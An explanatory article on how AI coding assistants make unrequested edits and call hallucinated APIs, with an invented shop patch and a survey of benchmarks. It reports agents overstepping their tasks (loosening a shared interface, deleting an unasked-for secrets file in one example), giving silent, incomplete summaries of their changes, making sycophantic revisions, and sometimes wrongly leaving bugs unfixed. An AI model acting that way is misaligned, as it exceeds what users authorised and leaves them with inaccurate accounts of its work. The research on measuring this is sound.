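# Unrequested Edits and Hallucinated APIs in AI Coding Assistants

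## What counts as an unrequested edit or a hallucinated API?

An AI coding assistant uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write or edit code. Programmers use these assistants to fix bugs, add features and write tests. Sometimes an assistant finishes the task but also makes unrequested edits, which are changes nobody asked for, such as rewriting working code next to the bug or altering a definition that other files share. Sometimes an assistant writes code that depends on a function or software package that does not exist. Researchers call this hallucination, their general word for model output with no basis in fact.

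How much an assistant can change depends on its form. GitHub, the code-hosting company, sells all the common forms under the name Copilot. With autocomplete, the tool suggests text in the editor, and the programmer sees every line before accepting or ignoring it. In a chat, the programmer asks a question and gets back an explanation or some suggested code. In agent mode, according to GitHub, Copilot picks the files to change, edits them, proposes terminal commands and repeats the cycle until the task is complete. An agent may therefore edit a dozen files before anyone looks at the changes. Agents typically need a person's approval for sensitive steps such as running a command or merging the finished work. The harness, which is the software around the model that supplies its tools, permissions and instructions, sets these limits. Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI are harnesses.

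A patch is the set of changes an assistant makes to existing code. A diff shows the patch line by line, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one. To find out whether a patch works, programmers run a test suite, a collection of small programs that check whether the code gives the expected results, but only for the inputs chosen for the tests.

Pieces of code use one another through interface definitions, which declare the names, parameters and types that other code can rely on. An interface change that can make existing code fail is called a breaking change. In some languages, a type checker checks that code matches these definitions. TypeScript, for example, is JavaScript, the language of web pages, with added type annotations that state what type of value each name holds. Its checker reports mismatches between the code and the annotations before the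 program runs. This is a form of static analysis, which means checking code without running it. The compiler then removes the annotations, which "never change the runtime behavior of your program", according to TypeScript's *The Basics*.

Most programs load packages written by other people. Programmers install these packages by name from a public store called a package registry. PyPI serves Python, and npm hosts JavaScript packages contributed by open-source developers.

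### One patch, four changes

Suppose, as an invented example, that an online shop has a function called `orderTotal`. It takes the discount off each item and then, by mistake, takes it off the sum again. Two items at 60 and 40 with a 10% discount should cost 90, but the function returns 81. A user asks an agent to fix the double discount. The agent returns this patch:

```diff
 // types.ts, shared by many files
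 export interface Order {
-  items: Item[];
+  items: any;                                       // change 3
   discount: number;
 }

 // total.ts
 export function orderTotal(order: Order): number {
+  if (order.discount === 0)
+    return order.items.sumBy("price");              // change 4
   let total = 0;
-  for (const item of order.items) {
+  for (let i = 0; i < order.items.length; i++) {    // change 2
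+    const item = order.items[i];
     total += item.price * (1 - order.discount);
   }
-  return total * (1 - order.discount);
+  return total;                                     // change 1
 }
```

Change 1 is the fix. Change 2 rewrites a working loop without changing its result. Change 3 loosens a shared interface so that `items`, previously a list of `Item` objects, can now be anything. Change 4 adds a shortcut for orders without a discount that calls `sumBy`, a method that JavaScript arrays do not have.

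The name `sumBy` belongs to a real function in Lodash, a widely used JavaScript library. A copy of Lodash's source code hosted by Internet2, a research-network consortium, shows the correct form, `_.sumBy(objects, 'n')`, with the list passed as an argument. The patch calls `sumBy` on the wrong object, and a reviewer who half remembers Lodash could easily miss the error.

With the original interface, the type checker would have reported that property `sumBy` does not exist on type `Item[]`. Change 3 removes that protection. According to TypeScript's *Everyday Types*, the type `any` disables all further checking of a value, so code can call any method on it, real or not, without a compiler error. Even `any[]`, a list of anything, would have exposed the mistake, because the checker would still have treated `items` as an array.

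The shop's two tests for `orderTotal` don't catch the mistake either, because both use discounted orders and the shortcut never runs. It first runs when a customer buys something at full price. JavaScript then stops with the error "order.items.sumBy is not a function" because there is no `sumBy` method to call. MDN's *TypeError* page, part of a standard reference for web developers, lists a missing method among the causes. Microsoft's *Any and unknown types in TypeScript* shows the same sequence in a smaller example, where calls on an `any` value get past the compiler and fail when the program runs.

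Deleting the shortcut would not undo all the harm. typescript-eslint's *Avoiding anys with Linting and TypeScript* calls `any` "infectious" because values derived from it tend to become `any` too. In the patched loop, `item` is now also unchecked. If somebody later mistypes `item.price` as `item.prise`, the checker will not report an error, JavaScript will return `undefined`, and the total will become `NaN` (not a number) without a crash.

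The type checker sometimes catches a change like this. If another file had contained `order.items.map(item => item.name)`, the checker could no longer have inferred the type of `item`. With the setting documented on TypeScript's *noImplicitAny* page, it would have reported an error at that line, so change 3 would have been a breaking change for that file. The shop's other files happen to loop through `items` with plain `for...of`, which doesn't trigger this error.

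### Bug or hallucination

The double discount and the call to `sumBy` both produce wrong results, and a failing test would look much the same for either. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) offers a practical way to tell them apart, which is to ask whether a perfect debugger could repair the code while keeping the algorithms, functions and packages it refers to. An ordinary bug, which the paper calls a code error, can be repaired this way. The paper's example is a quicksort with a wrong boundary, where the algorithm is real and only the boundary needs correcting. The double discount is also a code error, because deleting one multiplication fixes it. A hallucination can't be repaired this way. No change to its arguments will make `order.items.sumBy("price")` run, so the debugger has to replace the call with something that exists, such as a loop.

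A hallucinated API is a function, method, parameter or module that the code uses but that does not exist. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of calls that a piece of software offers to other code. A hallucinated package is a library name that a model produces but no package registry lists. Dasu and colleagues define hallucination more broadly, to include false claims in programs that compile and run, such as a comment stating that the program factors numbers in polynomial time by a "breakthrough" method that nobody has published.

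Real functions used for the wrong purpose are harder to classify. Dasu and colleagues treat such a use as an error if the function could meet the requirement under some reading, and as a hallucination if the model's output describes behaviour that the function lacks. If the shop wants totals rounded to the cent, a patch that uses `Math.round`, which rounds to whole numbers, contains an error. If the patch also has a comment saying that `Math.round` keeps two decimals, it contains a hallucination, although the executable code is identical.

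Other researchers define hallucination more loosely. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucinations in code as output that is syntactically correct but semantically incorrect, impossible to execute or inconsistent with what the user intended. Read literally, that definition also covers the double discount, provided a model wrote it. The review lists the difference between hallucination and mistake among the field's open problems, and suggests that only hallucinations involve "confident yet unfounded generation". The debugger test is more useful for functions and packages, because confidence is hard to judge from a line of code, while anyone can look up whether arrays have a `sumBy` method.

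Whether an API exists depends on the date and the project. A method may be present in one version of a library but absent from the version a project has installed. Dasu and colleagues class invented modules, compiler flags and versions as relative hallucinations, which are false today but could become true. They contrast these with absolute hallucinations, such as a program that solves the halting problem. JavaScript arrays have no `sumBy` method, but the language's maintainers could add one. An invented package name can become real much sooner, because an attacker can register it.

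### Unneeded or unauthorised

An unrequested edit is a change that the user did not ask for and the task did not require. The second condition is needed because users don't spell out every line, so assistants have to fill in the gaps. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a commentary on the company's rules for how its models should behave, says a model working as an agent should fill in missing details while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". If the discount fix had needed an extra parameter in `orderTotal`, updating every file that calls the function would have been part of the job, whether or not the user mentioned those files.

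Deciding what a task requires takes judgement, so researchers have looked for something they can measure instead. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, undo each separate block of a finished patch in turn and rerun the task's tests. If the tests then fail, the block counts as needed. In the shop example, undoing change 1 brings back the double discount, and both tests fail. Both tests still pass after undoing the loop rewrite or the `sumBy` shortcut. They also pass after restoring `Item[]`, because although the type checker would report the bad call, TypeScript's compiler by default still produces a runnable program when it finds type errors. By this measure, only one of the four changes was needed.

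The measure can count a useful line as unneeded if the tests don't cover what it does. For example, a line that rounds totals to whole cents may be what the shop wants, even though neither test checks cents. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the share of unneeded blocks as an upper limit on the true excess.

Over-editing is narrower: it means changing more code than the task needs while still solving it. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) define it for bug repair as a correct repair that goes beyond the minimal fix. They prefer small patches because these give reviewers less to read, preserve design choices that nobody wrote down, and are less likely to break behaviour that the tests do not cover. They exclude refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and new features because a broad rewrite may be intended in those cases. Whether an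 edit is excessive therefore depends on the request. If the user had written "clean up this function and fix the discount", the new loop would have been within the request, even if it was not an obvious improvement.

Whether an action is overeager depends on whether the user authorised it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to tidy a folder containing some junk, two project files and `.env.old`, the only copy of a set of production passwords and keys. A cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest, while an overeager one completes the tidying but also deletes `.env.old`. *SNARE* (2026) likewise defines the behaviour as completing a harmless request while also taking unauthorised actions.

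Qu and colleagues formally define an overeager action as one that the request authorises neither explicitly nor implicitly, and that does one of two things. It either changes the state of the environment (files, running processes, network connections, version history) or reads from a list of sensitive places fixed in advance, such as the folder that holds a user's login keys. An agent that reads the shop's ordinary source files to understand the discount is therefore not overeager, and an intention that the agent never carries out does not count.

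The formula is exact except for *A*, which users rarely write down. Rewriting a loop inside the function that the user wanted fixed is surely within bounds, even if it is pointless, while deleting last year's price list because it looked out of date would be out of bounds. Change 3 is less clear because it edits a file that the user never mentioned and that other people's code depends on. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether it is unauthorised as well as unneeded.

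These labels can overlap. Change 4 is an unrequested edit that contains a hallucinated API, but an assistant can also use an invented function in a fix the user requested.

### Silent changes

The patch in the example is silent, meaning that the compiler reports no error, no test fails, and the assistant's summary leaves out some of the changes. The summary might be "Fixed the double discount in `orderTotal`; all tests pass," which is true. The diff shows all four changes, but a user who trusts the summary may not open it.

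Stack Overflow's first-person essay *Black box AI drift* describes one such case. The writer, a former developer who now designs developer tools, asked an assistant for a simple lint rule, an automatic check that flags a pattern in code. The assistant built an elaborate filtering system around the rule, which quietly suppressed some of the rule's findings. The writer noticed only because they spotted an unfamiliar constant as the code scrolled past. One anecdote doesn't show how common this is, but it illustrates why disclosure matters. According to the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), ways to limit the damage from a model's errors include staying within bounds, controlling side effects and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves.

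Not every unrequested edit is harmful. Goel and colleagues count test edits separately from unneeded code, partly because reviewers may welcome many of them. If the agent in the example had added a third test, for an order at full price, that edit would also have been unrequested, but the test would have failed on `sumBy` the first time it ran.

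## Do models rewrite more than a small fix needs?

Many models rewrite more than a small fix needs, although the amount varies several-fold between models. The most direct evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who measured over-editing on planted bugs. They took 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench, a public set of programming tasks with reference solutions and tests. A script put one bug into 232 of the functions and two into the other 168, for example by turning `<` into `<=` or shifting a list index by one. Every altered function failed its tests. Undoing the script's changes gave the researchers a known minimal repair for each function. Half of these repairs change a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark), and none changes more than two lines.

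One of the functions had an off-by-one error, and changing one line makes all five tests pass. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new code validated the input, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. It passed the same five tests, so a benchmark that only runs tests would score it the same as the one-line fix. Zhu and colleagues then gave the function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose five answers all passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60 per model.

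### Excess edit distance

To compare repairs across functions, Zhu and colleagues count the fewest token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the buggy code into the repaired code. They divide this count by the length of the longer version, then subtract the score of the known repair:

```
d(X, Y) = token edits between X and Y / tokens in the longer of the two
excess  = d(model's repair, buggy code) - d(known repair, buggy code)
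```

If a function has 100 tokens and one is wrong, the known repair substitutes that token and scores 1/100, or 0.01. A model that makes the same substitution but also inserts 50 tokens has made 51 edits, and the function is now 150 tokens long, so its repair scores 51/150, or 0.34. The excess is the difference between the two scores, 0.33. A repair no larger than the known one has an excess of zero or less. The excess rises more slowly as the model inserts more tokens, because they also lengthen the function. Inserting 100 tokens instead of 50 raises the excess only to about 0.5.

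The calculation ignores comments and formatting, and the averages cover only repairs that pass the tests. A second measure, added cognitive complexity, scores the extra branches and nesting that a reader has to follow.

Three developers with five to ten years' experience compared 100 pairs of passing repairs, without knowing which models had written them, to check whether the measures match reviewers' judgments. When a majority had a preference, they found the repair with the lower excess easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. Lower added complexity matched their preferences less often, in 73% of cases for ease of review and 69% for faithfulness.

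A large repair can be reasonable, since many bugs have more than one good fix. One annotator examined 100 passing repairs with high excess edit distance and found unnecessary edits in 79, valid alternative fixes in 17 and no clear answer in 4. The measure therefore somewhat overstates how much of the code was unneeded, but it is a good guide to the burden on a reviewer.

### Differences between models and bugs

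Each model received two versions of the request. The plain version ended "Fix and complete my function." The other added "but keep as much of the original code as possible." Some models have a reasoning option, which lets them work through a problem at length before answering. The table gives results for six models with this option turned off or at its lowest setting.

| Model | Excess, plain request | Excess, with "keep" clause | Tests passed, plain | Tests passed, with clause |
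|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.070 | 0.056 | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.129 | 0.082 | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.152 | 0.080 | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.275 | 0.210 | 77.5% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.157 | 80.8% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.327 | 0.285 | 77.0% | 78.2% |

Models that repair code well can still over-edit. GPT-5.5 repaired four out of five functions, but it made more than four times as much unnecessary change as Claude Opus 4.7, which repaired more functions. Over-editing did not consistently decrease in newer models. It decreased between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but Claude Opus 4.7 with reasoning made slightly larger repairs than Claude Opus 4.6.

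The size of repairs varies widely around these averages. On an expanded set of 2,000 damaged functions, five leading models produced 8,195 passing repairs. About a third were no larger than the known repair, and half had an excess of 0.1 or less. Only 530, or 6%, had an excess of at least 0.5, roughly the score of a repair that doubles the length of the function. Rewrites on the scale of GPT-5.4's 60 lines are thus a minority, but reviewers have a lot of extra code to read when a model produces them regularly.

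Boundary bugs led to the most excessive repairs. The average excess was 0.353 for wrong slice bounds, which select the wrong stretch of a list, although 87% of those repairs passed. Wrong list indexes were second, at 0.244. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models take such a bug as a sign of missing safety checks and so treat the surrounding code as unreliable. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Slice bugs were also rare, making up only three of the 568 bugs planted in the main set of 400 functions.

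More reasoning did not reliably help. Under the plain request, it slightly reduced the excess for most of the models compared, but it made GPT-5.5's repairs considerably more complex. Larger models did not always have less excess either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, larger models generally passed more tests, but the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

### What the extra code does

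Zhu and colleagues sorted the 530 largest repairs into five patterns. A repair can show more than one pattern, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Pattern | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive checks | 64.2% | GPT-5.5 added JSON parsing and checks for infinite values when one condition was wrong |
| Rewritten data flow | 63.2% | DeepSeek V3.2 replaced a simple count of fruit with new dictionaries and loops |
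| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | GPT-5.5 saved processor readings as one JSON array instead of one record per line |
| Added features | 23.6% | DeepSeek V3.2 gave a plot a legend, a grid and extra lines |
| Fallback resources | 3.2% | GPT-5.5 added a built-in word list in case the usual one was missing |

A reviewer might welcome some of the defensive checks, but changed outputs are more worrying. A program that reads the processor log line by line would fail on the new file, even though the repair passed every test for the function that writes the log.

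These shares are approximate, because GPT-5.5 proposed the categories, applied the labels, and wrote 213 of the 530 repairs. Leaving out those repairs lowers the share with defensive checks to 53%. When five models labelled a sample independently, they agreed least about changed outputs, so the 34.7% is the least certain figure in the table.

### Asking the model to keep the code

The "keep" clause reduced the excess in all 50 model settings that Zhu and colleagues tried. The average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and added complexity fell by 27%. The share of functions repaired also rose, from 81.5% to 83.7%, with gains in 40 of the 50 settings, though the test covered only bugs that a small patch can fix.

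The exact wording mattered less than the request itself. Qwen3-14B had an excess of 0.123 under the plain request and 0.074 with the clause. A limit of three edited lines lowered the excess to 0.024, and the model still repaired about as many functions as before. Telling it to find the bug before fixing it gave an excess of 0.050 and the most successful repairs of any wording.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that models misread a repair request as a request for robust code, and that the clause corrects this. The improvement supports their reading, since each model had the same skill in both cases. But the clause does not remove the differences between models. GPT-5.5 had more than twice as much excess with the clause as Claude Opus 4.7 had without it.

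### Training for small edits

Users have to remember to include the clause, so Zhu and colleagues also tried to make small edits the default. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on damaged programs. They then tested it on the kinds of bug it had trained on and on 20 new kinds, such as swapping `min` and `max`.

Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the exact reversals of the planted bugs. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own repairs and received a score for each. A failed repair scored −0.2, and a passing one scored 0.1 minus its excess. A passing repair with an excess of 0.4 therefore scored −0.3, which is lower than the score for a failed repair.

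| Training method | Familiar bugs repaired | New bugs repaired | Excess on new bugs | General coding score (32.6% before training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on exact reversals | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Supervised, on the model's own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The model trained on exact reversals had apparently learned to spot and undo particular kinds of damage. It fixed fewer than half the programs with unfamiliar bugs, and it lost nearly half of its general coding score. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to supervised training overfitting to narrow, artificial data. In the middle row of the table, supervised training on repairs the model had written itself carried over to new bugs almost as well as reinforcement learning did, so the scripted answers seem to have caused much of the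 failure. Reinforcement learning still produced patches with half the excess and preserved the model's general ability.

The trained model also made smaller edits on real bugs in Java, a language the training did not include. On single-method bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults from Java projects, its repairs averaged 35 token edits, down from 52 before training. It repaired only 7% of these bugs, about the same as before.

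The reward used in training matters as much as the method. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B using reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct repairs. On a Python benchmark, the share of correct repairs rose from 86.3% to 89.8%, but the share that were both correct and no larger than the reference fix fell from 60.7% to 47.4%. They then added a penalty for larger edits, which applied only once the model was repairing a given bug often enough. Correct repairs reached 91.2%, and those no larger than the reference fix reached 81.6%. Training that rewards only passing tests can therefore teach a model to over-edit. It is less certain that this explains the habits of commercial models, because both training experiments used small open models.

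### A second benchmark

Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, reached similar conclusions with different bugs and a different measure. They had language models write the bugs, placed one to four single-line bugs in each of 5,751 programs, and told every model under test to make minimal edits. Their main measure, precision, is the share of edited lines that the repair needed. If a model changes ten lines when one would have fixed the bug, its precision is 10%. A correct fix can run up to two lines over the reference fix without penalty if it needs them.

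GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both passed the tests on about 76% of the programs, but precision was 40% for GPT-5.1-Codex and 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures somewhat understate the models' precision, because Chai and colleagues had first removed 1,838 programs that nearly every model repaired perfectly. With those programs included, precision rises to 50% and 78%, which is still a wide gap.

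They also built a set of 484 programs with multi-line bugs, some in project files more than a thousand lines long. GPT-5.5 passed the tests on 84% of these programs, with a precision of 61%. Claude Opus 4.7 passed on 76%, with a precision of 78%. As in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 made the less precise repairs, but this time it fixed more programs.

Removing the instruction to make minimal edits had a larger effect here. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 40 percentage points of precision, and GPT-5.1-Codex fell below 20%. Giving models three attempts and showing them the test results helped them fix more bugs but did not make their edits more precise. This is unsurprising, since test results prompt a model to fix failures but give it no reason to undo an unneeded change once the tests pass. Claude Code, working as an agent with the same feedback, reached a precision of about 50%.

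Most of the oversized repairs still worked. Chai and colleagues took 216 patches that passed the original tests but differed from the reference fix, and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with larger hidden test suites. LeetCode rejected only four. Those four had an average precision of 25%, compared with 45% for the accepted patches. This is some evidence that heavy rewriting causes hidden faults, but four rejections are too few to prove it.

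Both benchmarks are designed so that the right answer is a small edit, and the functions used by Zhu and colleagues average only ten lines. In a real project, a bug may be a good reason to restructure the code, and the size of a patch in a whole repository does not show whether all of it was needed. Zhu and colleagues also measure changes only inside the function being repaired. Their measure would count the rewritten loop in the online shop example, but not the loosened `Order` interface in another file.

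### When no edit is needed

Judging whether an edit was excessive is simpler when the code already works. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such cases, FixedBench, from 200 real bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of problems from open-source Python projects. They applied each project's own fix, then gave the agent the old report as if the bug were still there, a situation maintainers face when two people report the same bug. The correct response is to leave the code alone, although agents may add tests, comments or documentation.

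Five models from 2026 or shortly before, running in their usual harnesses, made unneeded edits to the code in 35% to 65% of the tasks. The conditions were favourable, since the models had a working test environment and the project's history listed the fix as the latest change. With neither, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made unneeded edits in 50% of tasks, up from 35%.

The instructions made a large difference:

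| Instruction given with the bug report | Unneeded edits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Unneeded edits, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is absent, report that and change nothing | 19.5% | 11.5% |

Telling an agent to reproduce the bug was not enough to prevent unnecessary edits. Gloaguen and colleagues used another model to classify what Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in each run. Under both instructions that mention reproducing the bug, Sonnet recognised in about 80% of runs that the bug was already fixed, but it made far fewer edits when the instruction also said that changing nothing was acceptable. More reasoning effort had no significant effect on GPT-5.4 mini.

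FixedBench counts any change to the code as a failure, even a harmless one. According to the classifier, 47% of the runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited needlessly under the plain report included at least one change with no effect on behaviour, and 87% included a fix for a similar problem that the report had not described. A maintainer might want a few of those fixes, but each one needs an unplanned review.

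Telling a model that it may leave code unchanged can make it more likely to stop without fixing a bug when an earlier fix looks finished but is not. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared 150 further tasks in which a weaker model had already tried and failed to fix the bug. Given only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code unchanged in 71% of these tasks, and GPT-5.4 mini in 77%. When the models were also told that they could leave the code unchanged, these rates rose to 81% and 94%. On bugs that nobody had tried to fix, the same instruction did not reduce the share they fixed.

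A small test suggests that newer models have the same habit. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) asked agents to review proposed changes to open-source projects, fix any problems and keep their edits minimal. Five of the proposals had no planted defect. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 reviewed each of these proposals five times, and they usually edited the code. The agents could not compile the code or run tests, and a request to fix problems implies that there are some. When they were told instead to fix the findings of an automatic checker, and it reported nothing that called for action, they made no code edits. Wynter's company sells that checker, and the narrower request may explain the improvement just as well as the tool does.

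Agents can also say that no change is needed and make one anyway. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked agents ten times in a row to refactor code that was already clean. They used a keyword search to find turns in which an agent seemed to decline further work or question the need for it. On a set of student Java programs, Claude Opus 4.8 still edited the code in 72% of those turns. These edits were requested, and a keyword search can misclassify replies. Still, the result fits FixedBench's finding that recognising finished work does not reliably stop an agent from changing it.

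Mistaken criticism can also lead to unnecessary edits. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), agents made an unnecessary edit after 56% to 80% of false complaints about their code, depending on the model. The rate fell to between 23% and 50% when the agent first had to record which claims about the code it had tested. It could then ask the user for a failing case instead of rewriting code that worked. On one model, rules that only told the agent to stand firm made it ignore more than half of the valid bug reports that arrived while the work was unfinished. When it had to record which claims it had tested, it attempted a fix for all 11.

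## Is the extra code in agents' patches unneeded?

Agents working in whole repositories write patches about twice as large as the developers' fixes for the same problems. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared successful patches from 28 repair systems on the November 2025 SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with the developers' patches, counting added and deleted lines. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers, and the median system changed 122% more.

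Asking for small patches appeared to make little difference. Systems explicitly instructed to keep changes minimal averaged 209% more changed lines than the developers, and those without such an instruction averaged 191% more. Zhu and colleagues tested each model with and without a similar request, and found that it reliably shrank repairs. Luo and colleagues instead compared different systems built on different models, and they describe their result as an association. A small effect of the instruction could be hard to detect among larger differences between the systems. For example, systems that revised their patches repeatedly averaged 406% more changed lines than the developers, compared with 96% more for those that did not.

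Luo and colleagues also tried to shrink finished patches from four systems. Prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to do this made the patches smaller, but each system lost between 29 and 44 of the tasks it had solved. A smaller model trained to shrink patches cut the average excess from 242% to 4%, and the number of solved tasks stayed about the same or rose. Most of the extra lines were therefore unnecessary for passing the tests, though many were never part of the fix. The largest patches came from systems that left test files and bug-reproduction scripts behind, which one system did in 320 of its 341 solved tasks.

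A good patch can be larger or smaller than the developers'. According to *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026), Claude Opus solved tasks with larger patches than the developers' on the FeatBench benchmark and with smaller ones on FeatureBench.

### Undoing a patch block by block

Goel and colleagues test directly whether each part of a patch is needed. The undo-and-rerun check from the shop example is the last of three steps:

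1. They take a run that solved its task and replay its file edits in order, recording which step last wrote each line. If the result differs from the submitted patch, they discard the run.
2. They split the final patch into units. A unit is a block of neighbouring changed lines in one file, and a new file counts as one unit.
3. They undo one unit, rerun the task's tests, and restore the unit before moving on to the next. A unit is needed if the tests fail without it.

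The share of needed units is the patch's necessity precision:

```
necessity precision = needed units / all units
```

Suppose somebody asks an agent to add a delivery fee for orders under 50 to the online shop from the earlier example. The finished patch has five units:

| Unit | Tests after undoing it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| New function `deliveryFee` | Fail | Needed |
| Import of `deliveryFee` into `total.ts` | Fail | Needed |
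| Line in `orderTotal` that adds the fee | Fail | Needed |
| New check that rejects negative prices | Pass | Unneeded |
| Renamed loop variable | Pass | Unneeded |

Three of the five units are needed, so the necessity precision is 3/5, or 0.6.

The method undoes one unit at a time, so it can miss unneeded code that other unneeded code depends on. Suppose the patch also contained an unwanted logging function and a line that called it. Undoing the function alone would make the call fail, so the function would count as needed, even though the agent could have left out both.

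Goel and colleagues at Microsoft applied the method to 7,660 solved runs by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI: 6,728 from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. They graded the developers' patches the same way, because developers also write code that no test requires. On SWE-bench Verified, grading resets the test files, so undoing an agent's test edit cannot change the result. Goel and colleagues therefore scored code separately from tests, documentation and comments, and the necessity figures below cover only code.

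### What the extra edits contain

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, close to the figure from Luo and colleagues. Outside test files the ratio was 1.09, and for code alone it was 0.86. Part of the apparent excess arises because SWE-bench keeps the developers' test changes in a separate patch, so the comparison counts the agents' tests but not the developers'.

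Goel and colleagues group unneeded units and ungraded test edits together as extra edits:

| Kind of extra edit | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 61% | 26% |
| Code | 21% | 58% |
| Documentation | 13% | 12% |
| Other | 5% | 4% |

DeepSWE tasks involve adding new features, and their patches have about six times as many units as patches for short bug fixes, which leaves more room for extra code. The finding that agents mostly add tests therefore applies to short bug fixes and should not be generalized to larger tasks.

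Many of the added tests were useful. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in patched code from 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68% of the bugs, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's own tests. About 5% of the bugs were caught by the agents' tests but not by the benchmark's. However, in patches that had both test edits and unneeded code, 38% of the test units referred to names found only in the unneeded code, so a reviewer could question both the test and the code.

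### How much of the code is unneeded

On SWE-bench Verified, agents' patches had an average necessity precision of 0.887, compared with 0.864 for developers' patches. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and four showed no significant difference. The three that left more were all versions of Google's Gemini Flash. On DeepSWE, the averages were 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers, and no model did significantly better than the developers.

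A score of 0.887 means that, on average, about 11% of a patch's code units were unneeded. That figure is low partly because more than half of the agents' patches had only one code unit. Such a patch scores 1 automatically, since undoing its only unit removes the whole fix. With all patches pooled, about 26% of agents' code units were unneeded, and 33% of developers'. In patches with at least two code units, the average score was about 0.75 for agents and 0.73 for developers.

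Goel and colleagues found that steps that wrote the fix produced 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code units, and later revisions of the fix produced 11%. Only 154 units, or 4%, came from steps in which the agent was exploring, reproducing the bug or testing a hunch. Before the main experiments, the researchers had predicted that much of the unneeded code would be left over from debugging.

The debugging share is somewhat understated, because code that an agent first wrote while debugging counts as part of the fix if the agent edited it again while fixing. A language model also assigned most of the labels, and the only check was a second model. Still, the gap is wide enough that some errors would not close it. Stopping an agent as soon as its own tests passed also barely reduced the unneeded code, because most of it was already there when the fix first worked.

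### Differences between models

Average scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 0.765 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.946 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The table compares six models' scores with their resolve rates, the share of tasks each model solved.

| Model | Resolve rate, SWE-bench Verified | Necessity precision | Resolve rate, DeepSWE | Necessity precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.900 | 67.3% | 0.790 |
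| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 0.912 | 49.6% | 0.866 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.4% | 0.889 | 67.3% | 0.749 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 0.789 | 68.1% | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.6% | 0.922 | 41.6% | 0.814 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% | 0.946 | 21.2% | 0.798 |
| Developers | n/a | 0.864 | n/a | 0.785 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks a model solved was almost unrelated to how much unneeded code it wrote. The rank correlation was −0.10, where 0 means no relation and −1 means exactly opposite rankings. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved nearly the same share of tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code units per task, compared with 0.34 for Sonnet.

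On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code, with a correlation of −0.59. Stronger models solving harder tasks, which need bigger patches, could explain only part of this, because the correlation was still −0.52 after Goel and colleagues adjusted for the tasks each model had solved. The cause is unknown, and the sample of 17 models is small.

The harness seems to matter much less than the model. Goel and colleagues compared some of the models' Copilot CLI patches with patches from other harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, on tasks solved in both. The scores differed by less than 0.02.

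### Code that the tests do not cover

A unit can be useful even if no test fails without it. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) built a tool that generates tests to expose differences between two patches. They found that some patches pass SWE-bench's tests but behave differently from the developers' fix. Goel and colleagues adapted the idea to check their verdicts. They had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that called the changed code, then ran each script on the agent's full patch, the same patch without the unit, and the developers' version.

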